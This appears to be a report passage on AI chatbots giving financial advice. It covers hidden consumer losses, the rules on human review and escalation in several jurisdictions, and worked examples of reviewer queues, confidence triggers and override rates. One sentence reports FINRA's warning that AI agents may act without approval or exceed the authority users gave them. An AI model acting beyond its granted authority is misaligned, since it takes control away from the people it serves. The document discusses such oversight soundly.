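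In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount later, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but a tribunal in British Columbia saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the site was more accurate than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages.

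The customer had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and could calculate his loss by subtracting one fare from another, advantages that most savers lack.

Some enforcement cases with "AI" in the headline have little to do with AI advice. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. These cases show that claims about AI are useful in marketing, but not whether an AI system gave bad advice.

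Press anecdotes are weaker evidence, and they include successes. In 2025, American news outlets reported on a woman with about $23,000 of credit card debt who paid off roughly $12,000 in a month using daily suggestions from ChatGPT. She said one suggestion led her to more than $10,000 in forgotten accounts. She might have found the money anyway, but the suggestion to look for it was good advice.

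Similar caution applies to accountants' estimates of how many clients have lost money through AI tax advice. Accountants see the clients whose returns went wrong but seldom hear from people who got a correct answer for free. Two accountants may also count the same case, and because accountants compete with chatbots for work, they may overstate the harm.

### Why losses stay out of sight

The shortage of cases is weak evidence that AI advice is safe. A regulated firm that makes a personal recommendation has to keep a record of it, but a customer who asks a general-purpose chatbot may be the only person who knows what advice she received. If she deletes the conversation, she can't reliably recreate it, because the model may answer differently or no longer be available.

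She also can't take a complaint about a general-purpose chatbot to the Financial Ombudsman Service, so if a year passed without an ombudsman's decision on one, we still wouldn't know how many people had lost money.

Many losses also look like ordinary market movements. If a customer puts £20,000 into a fund that charges 0.8% instead of one that charges 0.1%, and both charges apply to the starting balance, the extra £140 in charges can look like a small fall in the market.

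| Share index over the year | Result at 0.8% | Result at 0.1% | Cost of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 10% | Gains £1,840 | Gains £1,980 | £140 |
| Falls 10% | Loses £2,160 | Loses £2,020 | £140 |

In the good year she has made £1,840 and may recommend the chatbot to her friends. In the bad year she may blame it for the whole £2,160 loss, although she would have lost £2,020 in the cheaper fund too. Her opinion of the advice follows the market, even though the more expensive fund leaves her £140 worse off in both years.

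The credit card costs her more, but that loss is even harder to see. If nobody tells her to pay off the card, she keeps paying interest as before, and no new transaction shows the mistake.

Some customers would not want to complain. Yonder found that 31% of AI users saw not having to discuss financial difficulties with another person as a benefit of AI. People who use a chatbot because they are embarrassed about a debt are unlikely to tell an ombudsman about it. Others will not complain because they feel, with some justification, that they made the decision themselves.

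Good outcomes are hard to see for much the same reasons. Nobody files a report after deciding against an expensive fund on a chatbot's advice. Counting known cases therefore can't show whether AI advice does more harm than good, especially when several million people in the UK use it. The Paypers reports that the FCA wants firms' incident reporting to include significant AI failures and near-misses, but this would not cover conversations with chatbots outside the FCA's remit. Researchers could learn more by asking a random sample of new fund customers whether AI had suggested the purchase, and comparing the charges paid by those who said yes with those paid by the rest.

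### Saying and doing

Most AI users who shopped for investments said they compared its advice with other information, and few consumers trust AI not to mislead them. But in the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, many investors took the chatbot's advice and chose the worse fund, although they could have checked its claim with a short calculation.

Both results may be accurate, because the investors had only pennies at stake, while the average AI user in the survey that City AM reported had invested about £2,350, enough to justify some checking. But a customer who agrees that chatbots can mislead people may still find a particular chatbot's case for Fund A convincing, because her general distrust of AI doesn't help her see what is wrong with that answer.

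What people say about an adviser can also be a poor guide to what they do. In the online experiment by Yang and colleagues, participants expected the AI to be more accurate than a banker, yet they followed its advice more often when a banker was involved. In the FCA's credit experiment, the people who were best at finding faulty decisions were the least confident that they could challenge one. A bank therefore can't treat the level of trust in a survey as proof of whether its customers will catch errors.

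A direct test would question and observe the same people. Researchers could ask savers how they usually check AI advice, then a few weeks later have them choose between two funds with help from a chatbot that sometimes recommends the worse one. They could record who opened the fee documents. If the savers who said they check advice were no more likely than the others to open the documents or reject the bad advice, the 78% figure would be a poor guide to behaviour.

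## What rules and supervisors require of human review and escalation

Customers can rarely see what an AI answer leaves out, so lawmakers and regulators often want someone at the firm to check it. Their rules describe the reviewer's powers and training, but none of the main rules sets a minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch. Several are only guidance, and one of the most detailed doesn't apply yet.

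| Rule or guidance | Status | What it asks of the person |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Binding | Intervene when a customer contests an automated decision |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | Binding since 5 February 2026 | Take a meaningful part in the decision, or intervene on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | Understand, override or stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias |
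| Hong Kong securities regulator's circular | In effect since November 2024 | Check the facts before the output reaches a client |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Guidance that adds no duties | Review outputs regularly for errors and bias |
| Singapore's FEAT principles | Voluntary, from 2018 | Handle appeals and requests for review |
| FCA practice examples | Illustrations that add no duties | Challenge the output and know when to escalate |

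### When a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender can still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must let customers ask for human intervention, give their views and contest the decision.

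A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on the automated result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *SCHUFA* (2023), which concerned a woman whose loan application had failed after a German credit agency gave her a poor score. When she asked how the agency had calculated the score, it gave only an outline and said that lenders made the actual decisions. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the agency could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't made the lending decision, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know the agency's method.

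The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal of a consumer loan in almost all cases. If a lender's staff review 1,000 applicants with low scores and refuse 990, the lender probably draws strongly on the score, even though an employee signed every refusal. If they refuse 600, it is much less clear whether the lender does so, and the judgment gives no percentage. A high rate of agreement could also mean that the scores are usually right and that staff reached the same conclusions independently, which only the case files could show.

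In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that people can ask which procedures and principles a company actually applied to their data. It suggested that a company could tell an applicant how far different data would have changed the result. This could also help a reviewer. If no change in the applicant's income would have mattered, the reviewer can see that the model did not use income, an error that many participants in the FCA's credit experiment missed.

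The UK has replaced Article 22 with its own test in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act lets firms automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Firms must tell customers about such decisions and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. British courts may consider *SCHUFA* but don't have to follow it.

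The Act doesn't define "meaningful". Older guidance from European data protection authorities offers a reasonable test. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An adviser who signs off from a summary while other cases wait has the authority to change the decision, but may not have seen all the relevant data.

Both laws concern decisions about a person. An app that recommends a fund leaves the decision to the customer, so its recommendation will rarely come under either law. A customer may have a right to human intervention if the bank's system refuses her a £4,000 loan, but not if its app persuades her to put £20,000 into an expensive fund.

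### Naming automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

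Giving reviewers authority and support addresses real obstacles to overriding a system, but making them aware of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. Professionals in a European Commission experiment knew when a system used gender in its grades, and the grades still influenced them. A lender could train its staff on automation bias every year without finding out whether they catch more errors.

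The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud, but it doesn't list investment advice as such. The EU has postponed the duty for credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so no lender has yet had to show that its oversight meets Article 14.

For investment advice, the EU relies on older rules. Under Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, a firm that advises through an automated system remains responsible for assessing suitability. The firm can choose whether a person reviews each recommendation, but either way it is responsible if the system fails to ask clients about their debts.

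Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission gives firms less choice. Its November 2024 circular on generative AI classes investment recommendations, advice and research as high-risk uses, and expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. That makes it hard to offer an instant chatbot that recommends funds. The check wouldn't necessarily improve the recommendation in the savings example, because every statement in the app's comparison of the bank's three funds was true. In the same year, Hong Kong's banking regulator asked banks to let customers opt out of generative AI and request human intervention as far as practicable.

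American guidance leaves more to firms' discretion. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggests that brokers keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used, and have people review the outputs. FINRA also warns that AI agents may act without a person's approval or exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and it asks firms to consider where people should oversee the agents. In lending, federal rules require creditors to give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the decision, but don't give applicants a general right to have a person reconsider it.

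In 2011 two American banking regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, set a standard called "effective challenge" for people who check banks' models. They said it depends on the challenger's incentives, competence and influence. In April 2026 they replaced that guidance with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI, so the main American guidance on checking banks' models does not cover the systems that write advice.

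Under Singapore's FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency), firms should give customers a way to appeal against AI-driven decisions. In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed fuller guidelines. Firms would rate each AI system by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, and controls including human oversight would depend on that rating.

### Why a person in the loop is not enough

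Mills says that as people move towards monitoring outcomes, firms will need new skills and "a clearer account of what human oversight actually involves". Freshfields (2026) quotes his view that capable models still need controls for reliability, consistency, explainability and accountability, alongside human oversight. Appointing a reviewer therefore doesn't make up for the absence of the other controls.

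In practice examples published in October 2026, the FCA warned that adding human review does not automatically reduce risk, as Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports. Review can give a firm false comfort while the underlying fault remains, and it can become a box-ticking exercise. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a firm that depends on human intervention should consider changing the model or its use. For example, if a bank's advisers add a missing debt to 40 letters a day, they are right to override the app, but the bank should also fix it.

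National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes firms that introduced AI tools before deciding who was accountable for them. When risks emerged, these firms had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the FCA found better-run firms define their escalation triggers clearly, although the examples don't specify a single model for firms to follow.

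TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, an industry response, says that some members wanted illustrative examples, while others insisted that any clarification must not become de facto rules. Examples may become de facto rules anyway, because supervisors can use them to judge whether a firm has met its existing duties. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers warn that failings the FCA detected at more than 200 firms may lead to supervision and enforcement.

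The FCA also wants firms to report errors they catch in time. According to Legal 500, Rusu said in her October speech that the FCA's existing rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses, and she called near-miss reporting for agentic AI "a regulatory priority". A speech doesn't create a reporting duty, and what firms have to report will depend largely on how the FCA defines a near miss. The bank probably wouldn't report that an adviser discovered one customer's credit card debt before she bought the fund, but it might well report that the app had failed to ask 5,000 customers about their debts. Banks can only report errors that somebody noticed, so a bank with inattentive reviewers could appear to have fewer problems.

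### What should send a case to a person

The table shows how five possible triggers for escalation would work for the customer with £20,000.

| Trigger | When it would apply | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Her order exceeds half her savings | A small order that she can't afford |
| Vulnerability | She mentions a bereavement | A customer who keeps her difficulties private |
| Missing fact | Her file has no entry for debts | A wrong entry, such as "no debts" |
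| Disagreement | She needs the money next spring, but her file says ten years | A mistake that appears in every source |
| Customer request | She asks to speak to someone | A customer who thinks all is well |

Only the missing-fact trigger is designed to find the credit card. The app can first prompt her for her debts, then escalate the case to a person only if she doesn't know the answer or her answer changes the recommendation. This is much cheaper than sending every incomplete file to an adviser.

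The amount invested is the easiest trigger for human review to apply, but a bank has to add up related orders, or a customer can invest £20,000 in four parts without reaching a £10,000 limit. Vulnerability is harder to detect. Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA warns against relying too heavily on language models to spot it without testing and safeguards. A bank can also run the customer's details through a second model and send the case for review when the two disagree, but if both models use the same list of funds, neither will suggest a cheaper fund that isn't on it.

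Customers shouldn't have to use particular words to reach a human adviser. "Are you sure?" could be a request for reassurance or for a person, so the safest design is a visible button that connects the customer to an adviser.

### What the reviewer receives and who can stop the order

The reviewer needs the customer's own messages, the facts in her file and their sources, the options the app compared, and the reason for the escalation. The hand-over should also include any unanswered questions, when the customer expects a reply, and which version of the model she used.

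An AI summary of the case might save the reviewer time, but it will leave out the customer's debts if the app never asked about them. A line that reads "debts: not asked" would be more useful than a well-written paragraph that doesn't mention them. Evidence that people do better when they decide before seeing a recommendation also suggests putting the facts first, although researchers seem not to have tested this order in bank hand-overs.

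The same record would help if the customer complained later. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service receives very few complaints about firms' use of AI. But the ombudsman has asked the FCA to clarify what records firms should keep, how customers can reach a person, and how to handle a dispute in which no human took part, such as one between a customer's AI agent and a firm's chatbot.

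Someone also has to decide whether to hold the order or carry it out while the case waits for review. Holding a fund purchase usually costs the customer little. If the fund is likely to return three percentage points a year more than the savings account, a day's delay costs her about £1.64 on average. Holding a credit card payment on its due date could cost her a late fee and damage her credit record. Whether the bank holds an order by default should therefore depend on which mistake it can more easily undo, a wrong delay or a wrong transaction.

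Any employee who sees a problem with an order should be able to pause it without asking permission, while releasing it might need someone more senior. If anyone can release an order but only a manager can stop it, approving it becomes easier than stopping it. Mondaq reports that the FCA also wants compliance, risk and audit staff to have appropriate authority to intervene. Staff will still hesitate to pause an order if doing so counts against their sales figures.

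A deadline for human review needs a rule for what happens when nobody replies. If the order goes ahead automatically after 24 hours, it may go through unreviewed on a busy day. If it lapses, the customer may lose an offer she wanted. The bank could instead pass the case to a second named person and tell the customer about the delay. Firms normally have a month to respond to a request under the GDPR, which is too long for a customer whose loan offer expires within days.

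### A queue of 150 cases

Suppose a bank's triggers produce 150 escalations a day and each takes 12 minutes to review properly. That is 30 hours of work. Four reviewers with six hours each have 24 hours, enough for 120 cases. Either the other 30 cases wait until the next day, or the reviewers cut their time to 9.6 minutes per case to finish all 150.

If the cases wait, the backlog reaches 120 cases, a full day's work, after four days. A customer who joins the queue then will wait a day before anyone opens her file. If the reviewers speed up, the bank meets its deadline, but each case gets 2.4 fewer minutes of review. The reviewers may well save that time by not opening the documents behind the summary, and the bank's records will show only that they reviewed every case on time.

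A fifth reviewer would bring the total to exactly 30 hours, but this still leaves no slack. On a day with 140 cases, the team has two spare hours that it can't save. If 160 cases arrive the next day, ten will wait.

Fixing the app could help more than hiring more reviewers. Suppose the reviewers record a reason for each change, and the person responsible for the system finds that 40 of the 150 cases arise because the app doesn't ask about debts. If adding the question settles those 40 cases, the remaining 110 need 22 hours, and the original four reviewers can finish them. But this only works if someone reads the reasons, has the power to change the app, and tests the new version before customers use it.

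### Why the model's own confidence is a weak trigger

A bank could have the model output a confidence score with every answer and escalate the answers with low scores. This takes little extra work, but many errors will not be escalated even if the scores are well calibrated.

Suppose the app gives 3,000 answers a day. It reports 98% confidence in 2,850 of them and 70% in the other 150, and both figures exactly match how often the answers are right. The bank sends the 150 doubtful answers to its reviewers, and 45 of them (30%) are wrong. Another 57 (2%) of the confident answers are wrong, and these go to customers without review. If the reviewers correct 40% of the errors they see, they will fix 18 of the day's 102 errors.

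Real figures may be less reliable than this, since a model that has no data on a customer's debts can still report high confidence. An update can also shift the model's confidence scores, so a threshold that flags 150 cases now might flag 50 or 500 afterwards.

Low confidence is still useful as one trigger among several, since the low-confidence answers in this example are 15 times as likely to be wrong as the confident ones. The bank should also send reviewers a random sample of the confident answers. A sample of thirty a day would take six hours to review and would include an error on a little under half of days. Over a month or two, the bank would get a rough idea of what the trigger misses, provided the reviewers recognise the errors.

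### What override rates can show

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. Banks can measure it automatically, so it is a natural figure for managers to watch, but reviewers who differ widely in accuracy can have the same rate. Suppose three reviewers each see 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 39, a rate of 3.9%. The first corrects 20 errors but makes 19 correct outputs wrong, which leaves 49 errors. The second corrects 30 and introduces nine, leaving 29. The third corrects none and introduces 39, leaving 89.

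A change in the override rate is more useful than the rate alone. If it falls from 3.9% to 0.5% while the model stays the same, the reviewers may have stopped looking, or easier cases may be reaching them. If it falls after an update, the model may have improved. The bank can find out which by adding test cases with known answers and having a second person recheck some cases, including ones the first reviewer approved. It shouldn't set a target for the rate, because staff would override outputs just to meet it.

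The override rate may also matter legally. After *SCHUFA*, a lender whose staff almost never depart from a low score will find it harder to argue that they don't draw strongly on it. But overriding a few refusals at random wouldn't make the human involvement meaningful.

### Tested designs and their cost

Researchers have tested some of the ways to improve review, but much of the advice about escalation rests on judgement.

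| Design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewer decides before seeing the AI's answer | Laboratory experiments, including one on loan defaults |
| Staff can adjust the AI's credit line | A randomised field experiment on trade credit |
| Staff see the main factors behind a recommendation | Good results with loan evaluators, mixed results in the laboratory |
| A separate question for each requirement | An experiment on court judgments |
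| A display of the model's confidence | Experiments with mixed results |
| A live list of signs of vulnerability | An FCA example without a published comparison |
| Hand-over forms, powers to pause and rules for missed deadlines | Recommendations only |

A bank could fairly easily test a new hand-over form by giving it to a random half of its reviewers, putting the same test cases in everyone's queue, and comparing how many errors each group corrected and how long each case took. Such results would make Mills's proposal for clearer oversight much more useful.

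Firms usually object that review costs money and slows down a service people use for its speed. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* describes a trade-off between the speed of automation and the safety of human intervention. The issue won't go away soon. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10% of respondents to the Bank of England and FCA survey expected AI agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned uses.

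As a rough estimate, the 30 hours of review in the example cost £1,200 a day at £40 an hour, or £8 a case. If the reviewers correct 18 errors, each correction costs about £67, before counting any good answers they make worse. This is worth paying to prevent a loss of £140 a year, but not to correct a £5 mistake. Review also causes delay, and some customers will give up on a sensible investment or loan while they wait.

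Mills considers controls of this kind necessary. According to Freshfields, his review calls monitoring, auditability and escalation "the conditions that enable AI to be deployed in regulated environments". The objection is stronger against requiring a person to review everything than against using a few well-chosen triggers for review. Even so, the bank pays the £67 while the customer keeps the £140, and when the correction moves her from the bank's own fund to a cheaper rival, the bank also loses the fee. A bank that considers only its own profit will therefore tend to employ too few reviewers.
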